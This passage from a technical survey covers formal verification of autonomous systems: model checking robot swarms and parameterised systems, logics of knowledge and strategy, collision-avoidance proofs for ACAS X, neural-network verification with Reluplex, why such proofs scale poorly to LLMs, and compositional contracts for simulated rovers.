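The problem is most serious for swarms, which are groups of simple and usually identical robots. Their designer often can't know how many robots will be working, because some break down and the operator may add others.

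### A robot that never catches up

Nembrini devised the alpha algorithm to keep a swarm together using only short-range radios. Each robot drives forward and regularly checks by radio for other robots. If fewer than α robots reply, it turns round in case it is leaving the swarm. When enough robots reply again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't collapse.

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked this algorithm with the model checker NuSMV. In their model, robots move one square at a time on a grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot that drives off the top reappears at the bottom. A robot can detect others in the eight squares around it. At first α is 1, so one neighbour is enough. Each robot is in one of two modes:

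| Mode | Enough neighbours in range | Too few neighbours in range |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Drive on | Turn round and switch to coherence mode |
| Coherence | Turn left or right and switch to forward mode | Drive on |

For every robot i, they checked the property

□◇ con_i

where con_i means that robot i has enough neighbours in range. Together, the two operators mean "again and again". A robot may lose contact with the swarm, but it must always regain it later.

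On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot has 25 positions, four directions and two modes, which makes 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. With two robots moving at the same time, the property held on every grid that Dixon and colleagues tried, up to 10 × 10, but with three robots it failed on every grid.

In one counterexample, robots 1 and 2 drive north in the same column, and robot 3 starts in the next column, heading south. The numbers show how many squares each robot is north of robot 1's starting point:

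| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | What happens to robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | It is in range and heading south |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | It is out of range |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | It has turned and is driving north |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | It is still two squares behind robot 1 |

All three robots drive at the same speed, so robot 3 never catches up. Robots 1 and 2 still have one neighbour each, so neither turns back. If each robot picks one of the four directions at random, there is a 1 in 64 chance that they start this way.

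Nembrini already knew that the alpha algorithm could lose robots when a single radio link joined them to the rest of the swarm, and he had designed an improved version, the beta algorithm. The check therefore confirmed a known fault, which Dixon and colleagues also reproduced in a separate simulation. Raising α to 2 or doubling the radio range did not remove the fault.

The property held for two robots only when they moved simultaneously, and failed when they took turns or moved at different rates. In one failing run, the robots lost contact, turned round one after the other and drove south forever, just out of range. Dixon and colleagues consider simultaneous movement the most realistic model because the real robots drive at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per step. This is plausible, but they settled on it after seeing the other models fail, and a robot with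 a worn motor would not fit it. The fault with three robots appeared under every timing model.

The property also becomes less useful in larger swarms. A swarm of four robots can split into two pairs that drive apart forever, and the formula is still true because every robot has a neighbour.

Dixon and colleagues proved that, when the robots move simultaneously, a suitable counterexample on one grid carries over to every larger grid. They had no such result for the number of robots. Typical simulations of the algorithm use 40 robots, which have about 10¹⁰⁸ joint states on an 8 × 8 grid. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) reduce the number of states by recording positions relative to a reference, so that shifted copies of the same arrangement count only once, but each check covers only one swarm size.

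### Counting robots instead of naming them

Parameterised verification asks whether a property holds for every number of agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, start from a template that describes one robot's states, its possible actions and their effects. A swarm of n robots, written S(n), consists of n copies of the template and one environment. For a property φ that mentions m different robots, the question is whether

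S(n) satisfies φ, for all n ≥ m

Since the robots are identical, it is enough to check the property for robot 1, or for robots 1 and 2 if it concerns a pair.

The main technique is counter abstraction, which records how many robots are in each state but not which ones. A hundred robots with three states each have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint states, but only 5,151 sets of counts.

The corridor with a token shows how this can settle the question for every number of robots. A robot is away, cleared or inside, and it needs the token to become cleared. With n robots, the system can reach only these counts:

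| Away | Cleared | Inside | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0 | 0 | free |
| n − 1 | 1 | 0 | taken |
| n − 1 | 0 | 1 | taken |

Adding a robot changes only the first column, and no rule depends on how many robots are away. In terms of these counts, a group of two therefore behaves like a group of a hundred. If the robots in a group of two can never both be inside, then no two robots in a larger group can be inside at the same time. Two is a cutoff, a group size from which the answer no longer changes.

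The faulty corridor design, which lacks the token, also has a cutoff of two, but it is unsafe for any group of that size or larger. A single robot has no other robot to hit, but two can collide, and in a larger group the same two can still collide while the others stay away.

Few systems are this easy to analyse by hand, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio simplify further. Their abstract model tracks each robot named in the property individually and records only which states the others occupy. With three states, there are only seven possible sets of occupied states. When a robot leaves a state, the model has no record of whether another remains there, so it allows both outcomes. This makes the model an over-approximation, so a property that holds in it holds for every swarm size, but a failure may be a false alarm.

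After a failure, the tool MCMAS-P searches for a cutoff c. A system of c real robots must be able to do everything that the abstract model with c − 1 individual robots can do, and adding more robots must not block this behaviour. The tool then checks the real system at each size up to c.

For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the abstract model failed. The tool took about nine minutes to establish that three is a cutoff. The property fails for one robot, because it has no neighbours, but holds for two and fails for three. It therefore fails for every swarm of three or more, probably because any extra robots can drive north with robots 1 and 2, as in the counterexample above. Checking three robots took 15 seconds and checking five took 197, but the check for seven ran out of time, so without the cutoff there would have been no answer for larger swarms.

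The result is narrower than "any number of robots" suggests. Any number of robots can fit on 25 squares only because the model lets robots share a square, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method cannot handle collision avoidance. They also keep α fixed as the swarm grows, whereas experimenters with 40 robots use values of 5, 10 or 15. The paper gives α as 2, but the reported results fit α = 1. With α = 2, neither robot in a swarm of two could ever have enough neighbours, so the property would fail for that swarm.

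### When there is no cutoff

Suppose robots need to work in pairs, and any two single robots eventually meet and pair up permanently. The property "every robot eventually has a partner" holds for even numbers of robots and fails for odd ones, however many there are, so there is no cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) also point out in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* that a cutoff need not exist. The search in their later method may never end.

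A better search algorithm cannot remove this limitation, because Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable. It is undecidable because a group of robots can serve as a computer's memory. Seven robots in state X, for example, store the number 7. The environment acts as the program, adding one by moving a spare robot into X and subtracting one by moving a robot out. To test for zero, it sends a signal that takes effect only if every robot responds, and a robot in X cannot respond.

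With a few such counters, a large enough swarm can carry out any computation. Deciding whether a swarm of any size ever reaches a certain state therefore includes deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

The exact wording of a property can also greatly affect how hard it is to verify. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) considers identical agents that interact in pairs. An efficient algorithm can determine whether at least one agent can ever be in a given state, but determining whether *exactly* one can be there can take time that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

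Researchers therefore look for restricted classes of systems that they can always check. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) identifies one such class using logical formulas instead of counters or cutoffs.

Other work concerns emergent properties, which belong to the swarm as a whole and may appear only when it is large enough. Dixon and colleagues mention an algorithm that typically moves a swarm towards a light only if the swarm has at least five robots. A check of three robots would wrongly suggest that the design doesn't work. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also from 2015, Kouvaros and Lomuscio formally define the problem of checking for such properties, give a sound and complete procedure for solving it, and apply the procedure to the beta algorithm. The procedure is compatible with the undecidability result because it covers only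 swarms that fit their model.

### Agents that join and leave

Parameterised verification allows any number of robots, but the number stays the same throughout a run. In an open system, agents can join or leave at any time. In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019) proved that checking such systems is undecidable too. In their proof, the swarm acts as an even less reliable memory, because a robot that leaves lowers a stored number without warning. Even so, no algorithm can determine for every program with such a memory whether it always stops, whatever state it starts in.

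For some classes of systems, they reuse the earlier methods by adding two states to the template, one for an agent that has not yet joined and one for an agent that has left. An open system then becomes a system with an unknown but fixed number of agents, some of which are waiting or gone. This works because they assume that only finitely many agents join during any run.

The translated problem is decidable if the effect of a step depends only on which actions the agents perform, not on how many agents perform each. This condition holds for some robots that form a common opinion by exchanging messages with their neighbours, but not for robots that share a corridor, because it matters whether one robot enters or two. When agents act one at a time, the method can still give an answer in some cases. A cutoff for a fixed number of agents remains valid when new agents join, if they wait for the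 next step that all agents take together.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested their tool, MCMAS-OP, on a tunnel that admits one train at a time. A controller turns the light red when a train enters and green when it leaves. The tool confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, and that the tunnel is empty whenever the light is green. But it also found that a red light may never turn green again. If a train drops out of the system while it is in the tunnel, it never reports leaving, and the light stays red. A robot that breaks down while holding the corridor token would cause the same problem, but a model with a fixed set of working robots cannot show it.

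Turning the light green whenever a train drops out would fix the problem in the model but would be unsafe on a real railway. Both safety properties would still hold in the model, because the train has disappeared from it. A real train that has broken down is still in the tunnel, and the green light would send the next one into it. To rule out this repair, the model would have to distinguish a train that has gone from one that has only stopped communicating.

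The train example has only 45 reachable states. A second example, in which robots must stop at the right place on a track with four positions, has 1.49 million and took 30 seconds to build. *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, the Imperial College London page that offers MCMAS-P and MCMAS-OP for download, describes both tools as experimental.

### What an agent knows and what a group can achieve

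Both tools build on MCMAS, a model checker that Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, designed for properties that ordinary temporal logic cannot express. Some of these concern knowledge. The formula K_A p means that robot A knows p. It is true if p holds in every reachable state that A cannot distinguish from the current one. For the corridor, a useful requirement is

□ (inside_A → K_A ¬inside_B)

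In the design with the token, robot A knows that B is not inside whenever A is, because in every reachable state where A is inside, A holds the token and B is elsewhere. This property fails in the faulty design, where a robot that has entered cannot rule out that the other has entered too.

Unlike a BDI agent's beliefs, knowledge in this sense is always true in the model, because the model checker computes it from all the reachable states. Checking knowledge can therefore reveal that an agent acts on a belief without sufficient grounds.

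Formulas can also express what one agent knows about another's knowledge. Lomuscio and colleagues use the example of a sender who repeats a message over an unreliable channel until an acknowledgement arrives. The sender then knows that the receiver knows the message, but the receiver cannot tell whether the acknowledgement got through. The message therefore never becomes common knowledge, which would require that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

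Other properties, written in Alternating-time Temporal Logic, concern what a group can bring about. The formula

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ ◇ inside_A

means that robot A has a strategy that guarantees it will eventually enter the corridor. With the token, this is false, because B can take the token again and again. The formula ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ ◇ inside_A is true if both robots can act at every step, since B can simply leave the token for A. The difference shows the designer that A depends on B's cooperation.

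If a strategy exists, MCMAS can often produce it. In one example, a general races three horses against a king's three, and each of his is slower than the king's horse of the same class. The general knows that the king will race his horses from fastest to slowest. The general's winning strategy is to lose the first race with his slowest horse, then win the next two with his fastest and second fastest.

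A strategy is useful only if an agent can follow it with the information it has. By default, MCMAS lets an agent act differently in two situations that look the same to it, so a formula can be true because of a lucky guess. An option rules this out. With it on, a robot that can distinguish 20 situations and has three actions in each has a finite number of possible strategies, 3²⁰ or about 3.5 billion.

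If agents may also base their choices on everything they have observed so far, there are infinitely many possible strategies, so a tool cannot try them all. This combination of partial information and perfect memory is the undecidable case mentioned earlier. A tool can still handle limited memory if the modeller includes the remembered facts in the agent's state. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, formulas about knowledge do not increase the complexity of the check, provided that what an agent knows depends only on its current state.

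MCMAS saves memory by storing sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which merge the repeated parts of a truth table. The savings depend heavily on the order of the variables. Checking the race with 40 horses on each side took less than four minutes with one order and more than 24 hours with another.

### How often a swarm fails

The counterexample for the alpha algorithm shows that a robot can get lost, but not how often this happens in a large swarm. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Konur, Dixon and Fisher used the probabilistic model checker PRISM on a swarm of robots that search for food and rest. Their model represented what the robots were doing but not where they were, and one version included only the number of robots in each activity. They calculated probabilities about quantities such as the swarm's energy.

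Counting works well here because it makes little difference which robots are resting. Counting the robots in each mode would not be enough for the alpha algorithm, because its fault depends on the robots' positions and directions. A model would need a separate count for every combination of position, direction and mode, or 200 counts even on a 5 × 5 grid.

The PRISM study still required a fixed number of robots. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) extends counter abstraction to probabilistic swarms of any size and tests it on a foraging swarm. This verification problem is also undecidable in general, so the procedure gives an answer only in some cases.

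## Physical motion and learned decisions: aircraft collision avoidance

When two aircraft are on a collision course, their safety depends on how far a pilot can climb in the next few seconds, so a proof has to cover the advice given to the pilot and the flight path together. The simplifications used for swarms and platoons don't work here. The swarm models moved robots from square to square, and the platoon proofs covered the agents' decisions but assumed that the controllers would prevent a crash.

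The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for large aircraft, to succeed an older system called TCAS. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate their advice so that the pilots don't both climb. Poor coordination can be fatal, as in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control issued conflicting instructions.

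*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how ACAS X chooses its advice. Its designers computed a table in advance that scores every possible advisory in each of about 648 billion states. A near collision lowers a score by many points and an advisory lowers it by a few, since pilots would not accept a system that kept interrupting them. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between table entries and issues the advisory with the highest score. Unlike a BDI program, the table contains no plans or guards that an engineer could read.

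### Advice and flight in one model

A hybrid system combines discrete steps, such as a new advisory, with continuous change, such as an aircraft's height. Jeannin and colleagues modelled an encounter between an aircraft with ACAS X, the "ownship", and another aircraft, the "intruder". Let r be the horizontal distance between them and h the intruder's height relative to the ownship, both in feet. A near collision means that the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so the safety condition is

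|r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100

The model repeats three steps:

1. ACAS X keeps its current advisory or chooses a new one that passes a safety test.
2. The pilot chooses any vertical acceleration a that complies with the advisory.
3. Both aircraft fly on for any length of time, following r′ = −s, h′ = −v and v′ = a.

The prime means "rate of change". The distance shrinks at the closing speed s, the intruder's relative height falls at the ownship's relative vertical speed v, and v changes at the rate a.

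A model checker that explores states one by one cannot cover this system, because the pilot can choose any of infinitely many accelerations at any moment. The researchers used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that if the aircraft start in a safe region and every advisory passes the test, no run of the model leads to a near collision. Like the token proof, this proof relies on an invariant. Luckcuck and colleagues list earlier proofs with related tools for a ground robot and for the control of surgical robots.

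### The simplest safe region

Suppose both aircraft are flying level and head-on, and the ownship's pilot reacts immediately to an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A faster climb would also comply, so the proof uses the lowest path that the advisory permits. If the intruder passes safely below that path, it also passes safely below every other one.

On the lowest path, the aircraft accelerates upwards at a rate a until it reaches the required climbing speed c, and then climbs steadily. Speeding up takes c/a seconds. During that time the aircraft gains c²/(2a) feet, half of what it would have gained at full speed. After t seconds, once it has reached full speed, its height gain is therefore

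ct − c²/(2a)

The intruder comes within 500 feet horizontally after T = (r − 500)/s seconds. The ownship keeps rising, so its lowest point during the dangerous period is at the beginning. It must be more than 100 feet above the intruder at that moment, which gives

h < cT − c²/(2a) − 100

This formula applies if the ownship has reached the required climb rate by time T. For example, suppose the intruder is 5,500 feet away and closing at 500 feet per second, so T is 10 seconds. The required climb rate is 25 feet per second, and the assumed acceleration is a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. The ownship gains 250 − 39 = 211 feet, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts less than 111 feet above it. If the intruder starts 150 feet above, a pilot who climbs no faster than required will pass only 61 feet over it.

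The complete region needs further inequalities, for example to cover an aircraft that is descending when the advisory arrives. Jeannin and colleagues described the region in two ways and proved them equivalent. The first states that the intruder avoids the lowest path at every future moment, which is easier to use in a proof. The second is a set of inequalities like the one above, which a computer can check quickly.

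*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human effort behind the KeYmaera X proof at hundreds of hours and presents a method that generates the inequalities automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same example to show how a safety proof can carry over from one formulation to an equivalent one.

### Assumptions about the pilot and the intruder

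Pilots don't react immediately. The ACAS X specification allows them up to five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three to respond to a stronger one. A second theorem covers this delay, during which the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction up to a chosen limit.

In the example above, a pilot who flies level for five seconds before climbing can safely pass over an intruder only if the intruder starts at least 14 feet below the ownship. If the pilot might accelerate downwards at a third of gravity during the delay, the ownship could sink 313 feet before it starts to rise. The intruder would then have to start at least 413 feet below. The proof holds for any values of the delay and the acceleration, but cautious values make the safe region much smaller.

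The model also assumes that neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, and that the intruder's vertical speed stays constant. Straight flight reduces any encounter to a head-on one with a narrower danger zone. For example, if the intruder's course passes 300 feet to the side of the ownship, the zone extends 400 feet in each direction along that course instead of 500, by Pythagoras' theorem.

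The assumption about the intruder is the most limiting one for a multi-agent system. If the intruder also follows ACAS X advice, it changes its vertical speed and the theorem no longer applies. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game in which each aircraft makes its own decisions. The ownship tries to avoid a collision, while the intruder may get in the way, perhaps because its pilot is confused.

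### Comparing the proof with the table

The proofs establish which advisories are safe, but not whether ACAS X issues them. Jeannin and colleagues checked the table in version 13 of the system against their inequalities. They recorded a counterexample when the table's advisory failed the test but another available advisory passed. If no advisory passed, they counted the state as unresolvable. The check took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

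The first comparison required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. The ACAS X engineers considered this too strict, because the system often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. The researchers therefore defined a "safeable" advisory as one that is already safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. To test for this, they calculated the lowest and highest positions the ownship could reach before the next advisory takes effect. They then checked whether the strongest advisory in the same direction would avoid the intruder from the lowest position, and whether the strongest reversal would avoid it from the highest.

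They repeated both comparisons for delays of up to five seconds and accelerations of up to half of gravity:

| | Safe if followed forever | Safeable |
|---|---|---|
| States checked | About 196 billion | About 648 billion |
| Counterexamples | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 32 to 899 million |
| Unresolvable states | 10.4 to 13.5 billion | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |
| Remaining states, where the table's advisory passes | 85% to 87% | About 98% |

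The first comparison covered fewer states because it included only those in which the system had not yet issued an advisory.

These percentages do not estimate risk, because aircraft encounter some states more often than others, and in some unresolvable states they are already too close. A counterexample is not necessarily dangerous, because the test can reject safe advice. When the researchers turned counterexamples from the first comparison into test encounters for the full system, ACAS X resolved many of them with later advisories.

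Other counterexamples revealed poor advice. In one, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, closing at 200 feet per second and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. If both aircraft hold these rates, the ownship will be 560 feet above the intruder when they pass 20 seconds later. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys immediately levels off after gaining about 68 feet, and the intruder passes only 32 feet above. A later advisory could still prevent the near collision, but the first one creates the danger. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

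A safeable counterexample is harder to correct with a later advisory. In one, two aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, both descending. The ownship's pilot receives an advisory from the table to maintain the current descent of 2,000 feet per minute. Even the strongest later advisory, to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, cannot guarantee separation if the pilot takes five seconds to follow the first advisory and begins the second after seven. An initial advisory to climb would have worked.

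Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification of ACAS X. The test covers the points stored in the table but not the interpolated scores between them, and it assumes that the system knows both aircraft's positions and speeds exactly. They also had not proved that a safeable advisory always leads to a state where another is available. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues later used a formally verified test to evaluate version 15, the final one, in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics*.

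### Neural networks instead of a table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal advice. It either advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is "clear of conflict" and can continue. Its table needs more than two gigabytes of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Developers therefore built a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than three megabytes.

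In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to verify these networks. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the intruder and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five advisories, where the lowest score is best. It has 300 units in six layers between the inputs and outputs. If each layer has 50 units, the network contains about 13,000 adjustable numbers, called weights.

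Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters. No matter how many encounters a tester simulates, a network can still behave badly at an input between two that passed.

### Verifying a network by splitting cases

Each unit calculates a weighted sum x of the values from the previous layer and then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

If x is positive, the unit is active and outputs x, and if x is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0. Once the state of every unit is known, the network is a set of linear equations, and standard software can check whether any input violates a linear property. However, 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

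A network with two units shows how to avoid trying them all. Suppose the input x is between −1 and 1, and the output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. Each unit alone can reach 1, so adding their limits gives only y ≤ 2. Now split on the first unit:

- If it is active, x is at least 0. The second unit is then inactive, so y = x, which is at most 1.
- If it is inactive, x is at most 0. Then y = −x, which is also at most 1.

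The property holds in both cases. One split was enough for two units, because fixing the first also determined the second.

Reluplex postpones even these splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the property. It allows a unit's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then tries to correct the mismatch. It splits on a unit only after five such corrections. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often shows that the unit must be active or inactive. Katz and colleagues report that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the others. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds.

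Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can still take exponential time in the worst case.

### What Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The times below are totals for all the networks tested:

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Holds in 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
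| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Holds in 1, fails in 35 | 23 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (first situation) | 42 | Holds | 8 |
| The same (second situation) | 42 | Holds | 3 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
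| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 |

Three further properties about consistent advice also held, each for one network.

The failure in the last row exposed an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

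The 35 failures in the second row reflect a problem with the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. That judgement may be right, but it means the error was in validation, as with the specification that parked robots could satisfy.

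The proofs have two other limitations. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and its checks on the rounding errors do not guarantee a correct answer. Each property also concerns only single advisories, so the proofs do not show that an aircraft that follows the networks' advice throughout an encounter will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest proving this by combining their method with the safe regions for ACAS X.

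### The largest networks that tools can check

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on a contest with 25 sets of problems and seven ranked tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate upper and lower limits for the values in a network, and splits cases where those limits are too loose. Each tool could spend at most six hours on each set of problems.

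The ACAS Xu networks are still one of these sets. Another uses VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard version has about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Its inclusion does not show that tools can prove every property of a network that size, because a typical problem in the contest is to determine whether small changes to one image could alter its classification. The ACAS Xu properties cover much larger ranges of inputs, and Reluplex failed on one of them for a network with only 300 units. The difficulty depends on the range of inputs and the property as well as the size of the network, so there is no single size limit on what tools can verify. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which presents a framework for networks that process images, still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the method's potential for real-world networks.

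LLMs are much larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16 and about 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. An LLM also runs once for each word or part of a word that it writes, and each result becomes part of the next input. A proof about a 500-word answer would have to cover hundreds of runs, with many possible continuations at every step. Some current tools accept the type of network that LLMs use, but they cannot come close to proving a property of everything an LLM might write.

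### When nobody can write down what "unsafe" means

More computing power would not solve the second problem. A near collision between two aircraft can be written as two inequalities about distances, and other physical dangers are similarly easy to express. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, describe a drone's altitude limits, no-fly zones and obstacles as constraints, so that a solver can search for a mission that violates them.

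There is usually no such formula for language. Suppose an LLM must never help anyone injure another person. An explanation of which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could help a parent prevent an accident or help someone else injure a person. The wording may be the same in both cases, so no test of the text alone can distinguish them. Even when the context is known, people may disagree about whether the explanation breaks the rule, but verification requires a definition that covers every case in advance.

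For aircraft, a small change in the input is a small change in distance or speed, which is the kind of change an engineer wants a proof to cover. A similar proof for an LLM would show that its answer stays acceptable when the wording of a request changes slightly. An LLM converts text into lists of numbers, so a tool could examine all the lists close to those for a given request. But most nearby lists do not correspond to any text, and a request with the same meaning in different words may have very different numbers.

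An LLM agent's actions can be easier to specify than its words. The rule "Never transfer more than £100 without approval" is close to an inequality, and a runtime monitor can check it. Broader requirements are harder to translate into logic, and if the translation is wrong, a proof could be valid but establish the wrong rule.

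## Combining proofs, simulation and monitors: inspection robots and rovers

An inspection robot has to recognise obstacles, plan routes, control its wheels and decide where to go next. No single method can check all of this. AJPF can check the decisions of a BDI agent but not the grip of the wheels, and engineers usually have to test a camera system that relies on machine learning rather than verify it formally. They therefore check the parts separately and then need a way to show that the results fit together.

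### A simulated Mars rover checked with four tools

A team on Earth makes most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, and each message takes 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated Curiosity a BDI agent that makes these decisions on board. The agent drives the rover from waypoint to waypoint. It should skip a waypoint while radiation there is high, and keep the arm and mast closed in strong wind.

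The simulated rover uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which robot software consists of separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. Cardoso and colleagues checked four parts of it:

| Part | Tool | Property checked | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | AJPF | After ordering a move to a waypoint, the agent eventually believes it is there | Reports of arrival reach the agent |
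| The agent's response to its surroundings | Dafny, a language with a built-in prover | The agent orders nothing until the wheels, arm and mast are ready, and the rover is never at waypoint B while radiation there is too high | Sensor readings are correct |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Each order starts on the right component and eventually produces a result | The model matches the ROS code |
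| The running system | ROSMonitoring, which generates monitors | Wind and radiation readings are never negative, and low values of both count as "fine" | Only the runs that happen |

They also assumed that the rover has a map and enough battery power.

FDR4 showed that every order to the wheels produces an outcome, and AJPF showed that the agent eventually learns that it has arrived. The first result does not imply the second, because the outcome can be a failure, in which case the rover has not arrived. Neither tool could expose this mismatch, because each examined only its own part. Cardoso and colleagues left it to later work to link the two results.

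### Contracts between modules

Assume-guarantee contracts are one way to make such links. Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues (2019), in *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics*, proposed them for robots whose parts need different kinds of checking. A contract consists of an assumption A about a module's input i and a guarantee G about its output o:

A(i) → ◇G(o)

A module's contract states that if the input meets an assumption, the module eventually produces an output that meets a guarantee. The contract doesn't specify how the module works or how to check it, so engineers can test one module and prove another correct.

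Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*, use the example of a rover with three modules. A detector finds obstacles in camera images, a planner works out routes that avoid them, and an agent picks the shortest route. To chain the contracts of the detector (1) and the planner (2), someone has to establish four things:

1. A₁(i₁) → ◇G₁(o₁), so the detector meets its contract.
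2. A₂(i₂) → ◇G₂(o₂), so the planner meets its contract.
3. o₁ = i₂, so the detector's output is the planner's input.
4. G₁(o₁) → A₂(i₂), so any output that meets the detector's guarantee also meets the planner's assumption.

It follows that A₁(i₁) → ◇G₂(o₂). In other words, valid camera images eventually lead to obstacle-free routes. Applying the rule again adds the agent.

Both modules can pass their own checks even if the fourth condition fails. In the example as described, the detector's guarantee is that it records every obstacle, while the planner's assumption is that every recorded obstacle exists. Neither statement implies the other. A detector that marks every square as blocked meets its guarantee but leaves the planner without a route. If the detector instead records only real obstacles but misses one, the planner may send the rover into it. The planner needs a list that includes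 every obstacle and has no false entries.

The chain's conclusion is also no more reliable than its weakest check. Cardoso and colleagues expect to test the detector rather than verify it, because it may contain a learning component. The conclusion about obstacle-free routes therefore depends on those tests, however rigorous the proof about the planner is.

### A rover in a nuclear waste store

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2022) applies contracts to a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. If a reading is too high, the rover should abandon the mission and return to the entrance.

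| Module | Assumption | Guarantee | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | None | It outputs exactly one estimated position | Reading the code |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | It reports that the rover is at a place exactly when the agent has ordered a move there and the estimated position matches | 47 simulated runs |
| Agent | The radiation status is green, orange or red | It inspects a waypoint it has not yet inspected, then orders a move to the next. It orders a return if the status is orange or red, or if no waypoints remain | AJPF |
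| Radiation sensor | The reading is not negative | When ordered to inspect, it records the inspection and classifies the reading as green (below 120), orange (below 250) or red | Proof by hand |

They derived from these contracts that the agent's guarantee eventually holds if there is exactly one estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative. They present this guarantee as support for the rover's requirements, one of which is that the rover eventually either inspects every waypoint or ends the mission because of radiation.

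The contracts do not establish that requirement, because none of them guarantees that the rover ever arrives. The navigation contract guarantees only that an arrival is reported correctly. A rover stuck in a drain satisfies all four contracts, just as two parked robots satisfy the corridor rule. The agent's program has a plan for a failed move, but it only prints "Failure".

A similar difference appeared when Luckcuck and colleagues applied their rules to another rover. They could derive that the rover recharges fully when required, whereas an earlier study that started from the requirement had verified that the battery never runs out. Deriving properties from contracts shows what the modules achieve together, but someone still has to compare this with what the rover is supposed to do.

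Two of the agent's guarantees can also conflict. If the status is red at a waypoint the rover has not yet inspected, the first guarantee requires the agent to inspect the waypoint and the second requires the agent to leave. AJPF did not expose the conflict because the formulas for the first guarantee include a condition that is missing from the contract, namely that there is no danger.

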